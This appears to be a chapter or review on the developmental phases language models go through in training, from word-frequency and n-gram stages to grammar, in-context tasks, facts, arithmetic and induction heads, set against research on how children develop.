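Jones and McClelland suggested that large language models begin by learning what each word implies about the next one. Checkpoints of real models show an even simpler start, in which predictions follow how common each word is, regardless of what came before it. Predictions then follow how often two words occur together, and later how often longer sequences of words do.

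### Predicting by counting

An n-gram is a run of n words. To predict the next word, an n-gram predictor counts how often the last n−1 words occur in a large text and how often each word follows them. It doesn't use a neural network. In the invented example below, the counts come from a billion-word text, and the predictors have to continue "The tired children walked to the end of the". The actual next word is "street".

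| n | Words the predictor sees | Its best guess | Count with "street" / count without | Probability of "street" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the | 200,000 / 1,000,000,000 | 0.0002 | 12.3 bits |
| 2 | the | first | 50,000 / 50,000,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| 3 | of the | world | 10,000 / 5,000,000 | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |
| 4 | end of the | day | 1,000 / 100,000 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
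| 5 | the end of the | day | 900 / 60,000 | 0.015 | 6.1 bits |

The five-word predictor makes "street" 75 times as likely as its frequency alone would. But it still ranks "day" highest, because its input doesn't include "walked". A well-trained language model can use that word, so it should assign "street" or "road" a higher probability than "day".

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared language models with such predictors at 1,418 checkpoints. Most of the models were Pythias, openly released transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and others were copies of GPT-2, an older transformer. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models, six each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV. Mamba and RWKV keep a running summary of the text instead of using a transformer's attention.

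The researchers took 77,999 sentences from the web, none of which occurred in any model's training text, and cut each one off before a randomly chosen word. At every checkpoint, they recorded the log probability the model gave to the missing word. They calculated the same quantity for n-gram predictors, using counts from the model's training text. If a run of words never occurred in that text, they dropped its first word and multiplied the shorter run's probability by 0.4. In the example, if "the end of the street" were missing from the text, the five-word estimate would be 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004.

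This gives two lists of 77,999 numbers, x from the model and y from the predictor. The correlation between them is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the pairs of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. A high correlation doesn't show that the model counts words, or even that its probabilities equal the predictor's. It shows that both find the same words likely and unlikely.

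### The phases

In all the models, the correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with runs of two, three, four and five words. As the correlations with longer runs rose, those with shorter runs fell, especially in the larger models. According to Michaelov and colleagues, *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern, based on how far Pythia's probabilities were from those of one-word and two-word predictors.

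Michaelov and colleagues mostly tested checkpoints at steps that doubled each time, which could blur peaks that lie close together. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had sampled more finely, with 222 checkpoints in each of five runs of a GPT-2-sized model. They found the same order, and the single-word peak came at around step 1,000. They also asked checkpoints to continue the words "This is":

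| Step | Training tokens so far | Continuation of "This is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | random tokens, including "gush liqueur Defense trophies" |
| 100 | 3.3 million | a string of commas |
| 1,000 | 33 million | "a few of the first of the same of the world's", and so on |
| 10,000 | 330 million | "a great way to make a difference in your life" |
| 100,000 | 3.3 billion | "a very important part of the process of getting your business off the ground" |
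| 1,000,000 | 33 billion | "a great opportunity to own a beautiful home", in North Vancouver |

The comma at step 100 reflects only how common commas are. When the models continued 100 other fragments of text at this point, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". Each pair of neighbouring words in that phrase is common, but the sentence as a whole is not coherent. From then on, the word right after "This is" remains "a", and the later words fit together better.

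### Why frequency comes first

Suppose a model can't use the context at all. It then has to give every position in the text the same probabilities, q(w) for each word w. If p(w) is the word's real frequency, the model's average surprisal is

−Σ p(w) log₂ q(w)

This is smallest when q equals p, so the best such a model can do is to copy the word frequencies. If it can use only the previous word, the same argument shows that it should copy the two-word probabilities, and so on. Each n-gram predictor is therefore the best possible predictor for its amount of context. A network that learns to use more and more context should pass near them one after another. (The longer route through attention in Jones and McClelland's small transformer suggests why this takes time.)

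When a model learns to copy word frequencies, its predictions of rare words get worse. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, observed this in the learning curve for "lollipop". With their vocabulary, random guessing gives every word a surprisal of about 14.9 bits. A predictor that follows frequency gives about 4.3 bits to a word that makes up a twentieth of the text, but 19.9 bits to one that occurs once in a million words. The rare word's surprisal is therefore 5 bits higher than under random guessing, even though the average surprisal has fallen. For much the same reason, Saxe and colleagues' network predicted for a while that salmon can fly.

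Chang and Bergen trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. They measured the average gap in bits between each model's probabilities and the word frequencies. This gap narrowed early in training and then widened again. The gap to the two-word probabilities did the same a little later. The models' predictions kept improving as they moved away from the word frequencies, so they must have relied on frequency too heavily at first, beyond the resemblance that any model of English would have.

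An LSTM's design might make it favour the previous word. The two transformers start with random codes for each word's position, so nothing in their design favours neighbouring words. Chang and Bergen therefore suggested that the phases may result from the task of predicting words. Michaelov and colleagues cautiously reach the same conclusion from a much larger set of models.

### How much simple heuristics explain

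Michaelov and colleagues then asked how well three heuristics together could reproduce a model's predictions. Two were single-word frequency and five-word probability. The third was similarity in meaning between a word and the words before it. To measure this, they used ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers that are alike for words used in similar ways, and compared the missing word's vector with the average vector of its context. For each checkpoint, they fitted

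log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ × log frequency + b₂ × log five-word probability + b₃ × similarity

where the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ show how much each heuristic contributes when the others stay fixed. In the first phase, b₁ and b₃ rise while b₂ dips slightly below zero. In the second, b₁ falls and b₂ climbs steeply. In the third, all three change more slowly and begin to settle.

The formula fit best at the peak of the first phase, when the models did little more than repeat word frequencies. At that point it explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's predictions, depending on the model. The fit later worsened but stayed above 50%. It worsened most in the largest models, which by then were also starting to outscore the smaller ones on standard tests of ability.

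The three heuristics also overlap. With one set of word vectors, similarity in meaning had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with word frequency, so the two shared nearly half their variance. With another set, the correlation was about 0.35. This overlap makes it harder to say how much each heuristic contributes, though it doesn't affect how much the formula explains in total. Similarity contributed with both sets of vectors, so frequency alone probably doesn't account for its contribution.

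Even late in training, word frequency still influenced the models' predictions, and they gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found a trace of this bias inside the networks, in a single direction in a model's internal space that encodes how common words are. This direction was absent from untrained Pythia models, formed within a few thousand training steps, and was also present in fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

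### When grammar appears

Models can get some grammar right using little more than counts of two-word sequences. In "that chair" and "that chairs", the words that must agree are next to each other, so the correct version is usually the one with the higher count. As this would predict, models pass some tests of grammar very early.

In *Probing Across Time*, an early study of this kind, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and tested 62 checkpoints. They trained a simple classifier to read grammatical information, such as each word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. The classifier made 97% of its total improvement within the first 20% of RoBERTa's training. They also used BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 minimal pairs each, which requires no extra training. RoBERTa took 36% of its training to make the same share of its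 improvement on BLiMP, although it reached that point sooner on subject-verb agreement.

When a model appears to learn grammar therefore depends on the test. Liu and colleagues used a simple classifier because a more powerful one scored very highly even on an untrained network, which had no grammar to find. The percentages also depend on the length of the run. Theirs lasted a million steps, so 20% was 200,000 steps, and the same learning would have taken half of a 400,000-step run. The order is more reliable, since grammar came before facts and common sense whether the model trained on Wikipedia, news or stories, and whether it had 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text.

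In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) studied the order in which models learn different parts of grammar. They measured each checkpoint's accuracy on the 67 BLiMP tests and correlated these accuracies between models. Among four small models that differed only in random seed, the accuracies correlated very strongly from step 10,000 onwards. A larger model's accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the small models when they were equally good at predicting text. Changing the training data between film subtitles, news and web pages made more difference than changing the seed, but this difference shrank as training went on.

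A few very easy or very hard tests can make these correlations high, so they need careful interpretation. A predictor based only on word frequencies scored 100% on seven of the 67 tests and 0% on eight. Suppose two models both score 100% on the same ten tests and 0% on the same three. On the other 54, each model's scores average 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. The correlation across all 67 tests would still be about 0.84.

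Two findings from Choshen and colleagues weaken this worry. Their models of different sizes also tended to get the same individual sentence pairs right. And predictors based on five-word counts clearly differed from the neural models in their strengths and weaknesses, even when their average scores were equal. So not every predictor of English shows the common order.

On some tests, the models scored well at first and then got worse, in some cases falling nearly to zero, so early success doesn't always mean that a model has begun to learn grammar. A model can pass one of these tests by always preferring "she" or "he" to the less frequent "herself" or "himself". The models lost this shortcut when they began to use more context, before they had learned the rule that should replace it. Choshen and colleagues also trained a variant that ignored word order. Early in training, the ordinary models'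 scores were closer to this variant's than to those of any n-gram predictor, but later they were closer to the n-gram predictors' scores. The models therefore seem to use nearby words before they use the order of those words.

Their models were weak. The small ones averaged 67% at best, and guessing gives 50%. Scores on some tests stayed near chance throughout, so the study doesn't show when models learn those parts of grammar. Evanson and colleagues later found that their models, trained from 48 random seeds, also shared a common learning order, but they tested a smaller set of constructions, chosen for comparison with children.

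### How much the runs differ

Two or three training runs can agree by luck, so for *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, until they had ten runs of each size, each with its own random seed and order of the training text.

The models began to learn gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000. Measured with simple classifiers similar to those of Liu and colleagues, the models' information about grammar and meaning increased fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 7% of the 143,000-step runs. Liu and colleagues saw this early learning in a model that fills in blanks, and these results confirm it for models that predict the next word. The classifiers' scores followed almost the same course in models of different sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

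Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden rises in loss and drops in performance, but both were among the ten runs of the largest model size. Ten runs are too few to show whether larger models are generally less stable. The weight statistics of the two runs departed from the usual path well before their test scores fell. This is of little use as a warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final performance reliably.

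Runs that learn on the same schedule can still disagree about particular questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on multiple-choice science questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ reached about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then fell to about 0.5. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that κ peaked early because all the runs started with the same wrong answers. Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in word predictions. Their five runs were most alike when their predictions matched single-word frequencies, then became slightly less alike, and later grew more alike again.

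### Whether the shared order is surprising

Part of this order is built in, because a five-word run contains the two-word run at its end. A model whose predictions match five-word counts must already be using the previous word, so it would be very strange if the five-word peak came before the two-word peak. Brainerd's objection about addition and multiplication applies here too. But the nesting doesn't explain everything, since a model could have gone from random guessing to using five words at once, without first overrating common words.

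The rest may come from what all these models have in common. They all learned by gradient descent to predict words in English text, where short runs of words recur far more often than long ones. Michaelov and colleagues think the prediction task may be the decisive factor. Their results from Mamba and RWKV support this, because the order stayed the same when the architecture changed. After step 80, the predictions of their three designs correlated at 0.93 or higher. But all three were trained on the same text in the same order, which probably made them more alike. These models also had at most 169 million weights and were trained on about 2 billion tokens each, less than 1% of the Pythias' total, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a large Mamba model would develop later in training.

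The timing of the phases varies much more than their order. Larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 copies went through them later. The models trained on a different collection of web text generally needed fewer steps than the Pythia models, even though each step contained a quarter as much text. Some of the agreement among the Pythia models may come from their shared learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the networks' internal representations changed fastest near step 2,000, when the learning rate stopped rising.

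Models therefore learn word statistics in a shared order, across nearly a thousandfold range of sizes. The evidence for a shared order in grammar is narrower, since the detailed results come from small models of English, mostly transformers. This is enough for a meaningful comparison with children, provided it compares the order of learning rather than the timing.

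## When in-context tasks, facts, arithmetic and reasoning appear

Pythia models gain information about grammar fastest before step 10,000, or about 21 billion tokens into training. They then train on another 280 billion tokens, which leaves plenty of time to learn other things. The 2021 study of RoBERTa found that the model learned grammar before facts and common sense, but those categories are very broad. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 91 small tasks to find when each model could first do each one. It tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights.

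They were testing what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order, from simple skills to combinations of them, even though nobody arranged the training text in that order.

### The order of 91 tasks

In a typical task, the prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new item, such as "walk → walking, sing → singing, run →". The correct continuation is "running". This is in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its weights stay the same. The tasks appeared in roughly this order:

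| Order | Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| 2 | String operations, such as capitals | b | B |
| 2 | Finding a fact in a passage | "John gave 5 apples to Mary on Tuesday." How many apples? | 5 |
| 2 | Coreference (working out whom a pronoun means) | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? | Alice |
| 3 | Simple logic | If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Is the ground wet? | yes |
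| 4 | World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| 5 | Arithmetic in several steps, and harder reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

Plurals and "-ing" forms came after capitals and before translation.

A string like "gTpigTHK" is unlikely to occur in the training text, so the model has to copy it from the prompt. Induction heads make this copying possible. These attention components find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that they form after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues had about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so they could see that copying came early but not exactly when.

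The position of logic is less certain. Three of the logic tests had only 12 questions, each with two possible answers, so guessing gets half right on average. The basic arithmetic test had 10 questions. A model that would get 70% right in the long run has a 38% chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10. This kind of chance variation can shift a task's date by a checkpoint or more.

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when each model first passed 80% accuracy, and calculated the rank correlation

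ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's rank in one model and its rank in the other. (With ties, the calculation is slightly different.) Suppose one model learns copying, plurals, translation and arithmetic in that order, and another swaps the last two. Two tasks are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Across 45 pairs of models, ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Liu and colleagues write that they tested nine models, which would make only 36 pairs, but their table of correlations includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The discrepancy makes little difference, since the nine models alone had a mean ρ of 0.79 under a stricter rule that required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row.

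The agreement extends to models trained on quite different text. Amber learned mostly from ordinary language and Crystal from a mixture with much more computer code, yet their orders correlated at 0.87. Model size seems to matter more than training text. The smallest OLMo-2 (an open model from the research institute Ai2), with 1 billion weights, had an order that correlated more strongly with that of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia (0.92) than with that of the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 (0.72).

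Some of this agreement comes from tasks that neither model ever learned. Liu and colleagues ranked all of a model's unlearned tasks as tied for last. Twelve of the tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on them throughout training. If two models both fail these 12 tasks and learn the other 79 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.34. If they shared 30 failures, it would be 0.69. The correlations therefore measure both which tasks the models can learn and the order they learn them in.

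### Combinations and their parts

Liu and colleagues built 38 of the tasks by chaining simpler ones. In one of these, the model must give the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so the answer to "run" is "RUNNING". The two simpler tasks are "run → running" and "b → B". If the hypothesis is right, a model should not pass the combined task before it passes both simpler ones.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. The study lists only 38 composites, half of 76, and does not explain the difference. In a random order without ties, a composite with two parts would come last a third of the time, or in about 25 of the 76 cases, so the result is well above chance.

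It also somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis. A composite that appears at the same checkpoint as its parts counts in favour, which could easily happen when checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. A composite that a model never learns may also count in favour, if Liu and colleagues again placed it last. In that case, the 12 backward-spelling tasks, nearly a third of the composites, would mostly count as support even though no model learned them.

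Brainerd's objection to measurement sequences applies almost perfectly here. Nobody can answer "RUNNING" without knowing both the form "running" and the capital letters, so it would be very surprising if the composite regularly came first. The 22 exceptions probably reflect the tests more than the models. All three composites that came before both of their parts involve finding a first letter. The separate test of that skill used whole sentences, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites used single words, which may be easier. Some composites can also be answered with a shortcut. Asked for the first letter of the Spanish for "hello", a model can copy the "h" and be right by luck, since the word is "hola".

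Knowing the parts may not be enough, though. Liu and colleagues averaged the network's internal activity over correct answers to each task to get one list of numbers per task. They predicted the learning curve of each composite task, except the backward-spelling ones, from the curves of tasks with similar lists. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average when based on all the other tasks, and by 24 when based on only the simple ones. Composites therefore share something that their parts lack, and the skill of chaining two operations is an obvious candidate. This evidence is still indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not stop any model from learning the parts.

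### Sequence or difficulty

The agreement between models depends heavily on what counts as learned. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with a threshold based on each model's best score. For example, if a model's best score was 40% of translations right, it reached half its best score at 20%.

| When a task counts as learned | Mean ρ | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
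| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For the largest OLMo-2 and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia, the correlation fell from 0.72 using the 50% mark to 0.09 using the half-of-best mark.

Liu and colleagues think the fixed marks are the better measure because they show roughly when the necessary mechanisms start to work. A weak model can reach half of its best score very early and still be unable to do the task. This is a fair point, since a model whose best score on a 20-question test is two right answers reaches half its best with one, which could be a lucky guess.

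But a fixed mark can make a shared ranking of difficulty look like a sequence. Suppose a model's accuracy on three tasks rises in a straight line from zero throughout training, to 100% on copying, 80% on plurals and 60% on translation. It passes the 50% mark on copying halfway through training, on plurals after 62.5% of it, and on translation after 83%. Yet it was learning all three the whole time, and it reached half of its best score on each at the same moment. Any other model for which the tasks rank the same in difficulty would pass the mark in the same order. Both would be like learner B in the first section, which improved on simple and nested sentences from the start.

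The study supports the claim that mostly the same tasks are easy for different models, and that models reach useful accuracy on those tasks first. This is weaker than the claim that "pretraining follows a curriculum", because it is less clear whether models also begin and finish learning tasks in a common order. With the relative marks, agreement between models averaged about 0.5, which leaves a lot of room for them to differ. Agreement was higher among the three Pythia models compared using the half-of-best mark, ranging from 0.75 to 0.87.

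The study also has little bearing on children, because its tasks were convenient for testing models and most have no counterpart in early childhood. Children don't learn to capitalise letters before they can work out whom "she" refers to, and no data exist on when they can spell a word backwards in capitals.

### How a model learns a fact

World knowledge came later than string operations in this order, partly because the test of it required more separate facts. Converting lowercase letters to uppercase takes only 26 pairs, all of them very common in English text. The test of capital cities had 184 questions, so a model had to know at least 148 capitals, some of them rarely mentioned, to reach 80%. The point at which a model passes this test is therefore a poor guide to when it learned its first capital.

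In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied fact learning more directly by training a small transformer on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies stated the same facts in varying words and order. For each person, the researchers kept some wordings out of training and used them for the test, so a model couldn't pass by memorising sentences.

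They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal predictor that used the overall frequency of each attribute but had no information about any individual. If 200 birthplaces were equally common, this predictor's loss on each would be log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. To get a lower loss, a model has to associate individual people with their birthplaces.

The loss quickly fell to the level of this predictor and stayed there for a long time. The model began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may be stuck near a saddle point, or it may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that birthplaces go with names. They think the second is more likely because the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The same pattern appeared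 in models of other sizes and in a network that used recurrence instead of attention.

During the plateau, the network was learning which earlier words to attend to. To predict James's birthplace, it has to use his name, which may be several words back. Until it attends to the name, the correction after each mistake is spread over irrelevant words, and very little of it helps store the fact.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training new models from scratch with attention patterns from saved checkpoints of an earlier run. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Models given patterns from very early checkpoints learned more slowly than models given the patterns of an untrained network. At that early stage, the network attends mainly to words such as "native of", which indicate that a place comes next but not which one. This helps it learn which places are common but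 then hinders learning about individuals.

This is better evidence of dependence than the order in which the abilities appeared, because the later ability arrived sooner when the researchers supplied the earlier component. Some connection was inevitable, since recalling James's birthplace requires using his name. But the experiment also shows that finding the name accounted for the delay, which nobody could have deduced from the task.

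The plateau became shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the k-th most common person proportional to 1/k^α, and the plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. With 1,000 people and α = 0.7, the 100 most common people would fill about 44% of the biographies. But the model then takes longer to learn about the rare people. It learned more in total when it trained first on a small group and then on everyone.

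Zucchet and colleagues compare this to infancy. Babies can't move around much and see a few familiar faces again and again before they meet a wider range of people and things. This repetition may help them learn which features of their experience go together, as it helped the network find the name. The study has no data from infants, so this remains a hypothesis. It is useful because it proposes a specific common cause and predicts that the distribution of a child's experience, as well as its amount, affects how early some abilities appear.

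As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in its training data, giving them definite but wrong birthplaces and employers. Before that, it had appropriately spread its probability over all the options. As with "goed", progress on one thing made the model worse at another.

### Gaining and forgetting single facts

Most facts come up rarely in ordinary training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues studied what happens between one occurrence of a fact and the next. They took OLMo checkpoints that had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens and continued training them, inserting passages about things that don't exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. In some runs a passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either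 word for word or paraphrased, and in others it appeared once.

Each time, the probability of the right answer rose within a few steps and then fell again. The rise was largest when the test repeated a sentence from the passage, smaller when it paraphrased one, and smallest when the answer required combining several sentences. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases but faster forgetting, so both ended at a similar level.

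The share of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. This means that a model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. In an invented example, a fact loses a fifth of its gain with every tenfold increase in steps:

| Steps since the gain peaked | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 80% |
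| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0% |

If this fact comes up every 1,000 steps, 40% of the last gain remains when the next one arrives, so the gains can add up. If it comes up every 200,000 steps, the model starts from nothing each time and will never learn it, however long the training lasts. Chang and colleagues propose that this is why models are poor at rare facts. They extrapolated the limit on how far apart a fact's appearances can be from their forgetting curves, and they expect it to vary with the type of fact, since seeing related facts in the text may help the model retain each of them.

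A model can also seem to learn a fact suddenly when it has learned it gradually. It gives the right answer only once that answer's probability exceeds that of every other answer. If the probability of "Kabul" climbs from 20% to 28% to 36% while "Kandahar" stays at 30%, the model's answer switches from "Kandahar" to "Kabul" in one step, although the probability of "Kabul" rose evenly.

Later checkpoints were no better at picking up new facts than earlier ones, which is the most surprising result for the comparison with child development. Larger models gained more from each occurrence of a fact than smaller ones, but a model gained about as much after training on 1.5 trillion tokens as after 170 billion. According to Chang and colleagues, longer training produces more knowledge because it exposes the model to more facts more often. So there is no sign of a stage in this period at which the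 model becomes better at learning facts.

Models may well get better at learning new facts earlier in training. OLMo's smallest early checkpoint learned the new facts much less steadily, and when Zucchet and colleagues repeatedly replaced the people in their biographies, their model learned new people more easily as training went on. Their model started from random weights, while OLMo had already trained on 170 billion tokens and had presumably learned where to look for names long before. Kendiukhov also describes experiments in which models learned new facts more efficiently when those facts were related to something they had already learned.

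### The school curriculum

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison because schools publish the order in which they teach it. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) used the Common Core, a curriculum that 41 American states have adopted. It specifies what pupils should be able to do in each grade, from comparing two numbers between 1 and 10 in kindergarten to solving pairs of simultaneous equations in grade 8, at about age 13.

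The researchers wrote a program that generated problems for 44 of these skills as equations and calculated the answers. GPT-4 then turned each one into a word problem and, without seeing the original equations, translated it back into equations. The researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. In a manual check of a sample, 97.7% of the problems that passed were faithful to the original equations. This produced 4,900 problems, and follow-up questions brought the total to 9,607. The researchers could be fairly sure that these were new to the models.

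Mishra and colleagues used these problems to test checkpoints of Pythia's largest model, and later those of OLMo. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports that the order in which the models learned skills correlated with the order in which schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra. The training text was shuffled, so its order did not produce this sequence.

The match with the school curriculum is real but easy to over-interpret. Common Core puts addition before simultaneous equations because solving the equations requires addition, so the order again follows from what is being measured. The curriculum is also a plan made by adults, who put easy topics first. It sets out when American children should learn each topic, and children's own development is only one influence on it.

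Difficulty alone produces a similar order. The average scores of the finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested in 2024 were:

| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

Ranking the grades by these scores gives a correlation of about 0.88 with the school order, without using any information about when the models learned anything. A half-trained model will tend to reach a fixed score on the easier problems first, as in the earlier example with copying, plurals and translation. The clearest exception is grade 5, which includes adding fractions with different denominators. The models did much worse on it than on grade 6. Such exceptions could be more informative than the general agreement, since they show which topics are harder or easier for models than their place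 in school suggests.

"Arithmetic before algebra" is also a coarse description, in the sense of Fischer and Bullock. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) lists "operations and algebraic thinking" in every grade from 1 to 5 and geometry in every grade from 1 to 8. Fractions first appear in grade 3 and ratios in grade 6. A strict comparison would have to track each of the 44 skills separately.

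Those 44 skills cover less than a fifth of the curriculum up to grade 8. Mishra and colleagues left out skills that require explaining a pattern or working with shapes, because a program can't easily generate and mark such problems. The remaining skills are mostly calculation. Even on these, strong models sometimes solved a problem but failed when the researchers changed one of its numbers or added a new piece of information. A teacher would probably hesitate to say that a pupil who did the same had learned the skill.

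### Reasoning that developers train afterwards

Pretraining checkpoints show only part of how current models come to reason. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues write in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* that recent advances in reasoning have mainly come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. For each problem, the model produces one or more solutions, a program scores them (usually by checking the answer), and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely.

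Long solutions matter because they break a hard problem into easy steps. Tsilivis and colleagues analyse, for example, the task of saying whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A model that answers at once has to use the whole string, while one that writes out a running result needs only the previous result and the next digit at each step. Their theory covers training text that contains both short and long solutions to the same task.

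Developers decide when each phase of training begins. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion weights to study the phases of modern training separately: pretraining, continued pretraining on further text, supervised fine-tuning (in which the model learns to imitate example answers) and reinforcement learning. If a model's reasoning improves sharply at the start of reinforcement learning, it does so because its developers changed the task, which they could have done earlier or not at all. Such a jump would not count as a transition by van der Maas and Molenaar's standard.

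Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) conclude from their experiments in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours the model has already learned in pretraining. This can greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a pretrained model writes out its working in 5 of 100 attempts and gets 80% of those right. In the other 95 it answers immediately and gets 10% right, so its overall accuracy is 13.5%. If reinforcement learning makes it write out its working in 95 attempts, its accuracy rises to 76.5%, although it is no better at either method.

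Siegler described something similar in children, who improve partly by using their better methods more often. For a model of this kind, the pretraining checkpoints would be the useful ones, because researchers could search them for the first few solutions with correct working, long before such solutions are common enough to affect the average score.

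## Changes inside the network and whether they are sudden

Brainerd would accept a stage as an explanation only if someone could measure its cause separately from the behaviour. Such measurement is much easier with language models than with children, because a checkpoint contains every weight and researchers can record what each part of the network does with any sentence. They have most closely followed the training of the induction head, a part that lets a model copy strings such as "gTpigTHK".

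### How an induction head works

If each word in the sequence "red lamp blue door red" is one token, anyone who assumes the pattern will repeat expects "lamp" next. A transformer can make the same prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current position in the text, and a list called a key from each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query, and copies information from them.

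1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word just before it and copies that word's identity forward. The position of "lamp" now holds both "lamp" and "comes after red", and the position of "door" holds both "door" and "comes after blue".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "red". This query matches the key that contains "comes after red", so the head attends to "lamp".
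3. The head copies "lamp" to the current position, which raises the probability of "lamp" as the next word.

One ordinary layer can't do this, because the key at "lamp" contains no information about "red" until another head adds it. The mechanism works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in the training text, so it also differs from counting n-grams.

### A narrow window early in training

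*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks these heads through the training of 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens and looked for heads that attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to predict it next.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning more broadly than tests with solved examples do. It compares a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses the earlier text well should have a lower loss on the later token.

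Early in training, this difference was below 0.22 bits. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it rose to about 0.58 bits and stayed there for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.58 bits means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as early in it. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there, the only place where the loss began to fall faster instead of levelling off.

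Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the change. After it, the models were much better at finishing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared several times in the text. But they were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". This resembles a child saying "goed", since in both cases a newly learned rule causes errors where it doesn't fit.

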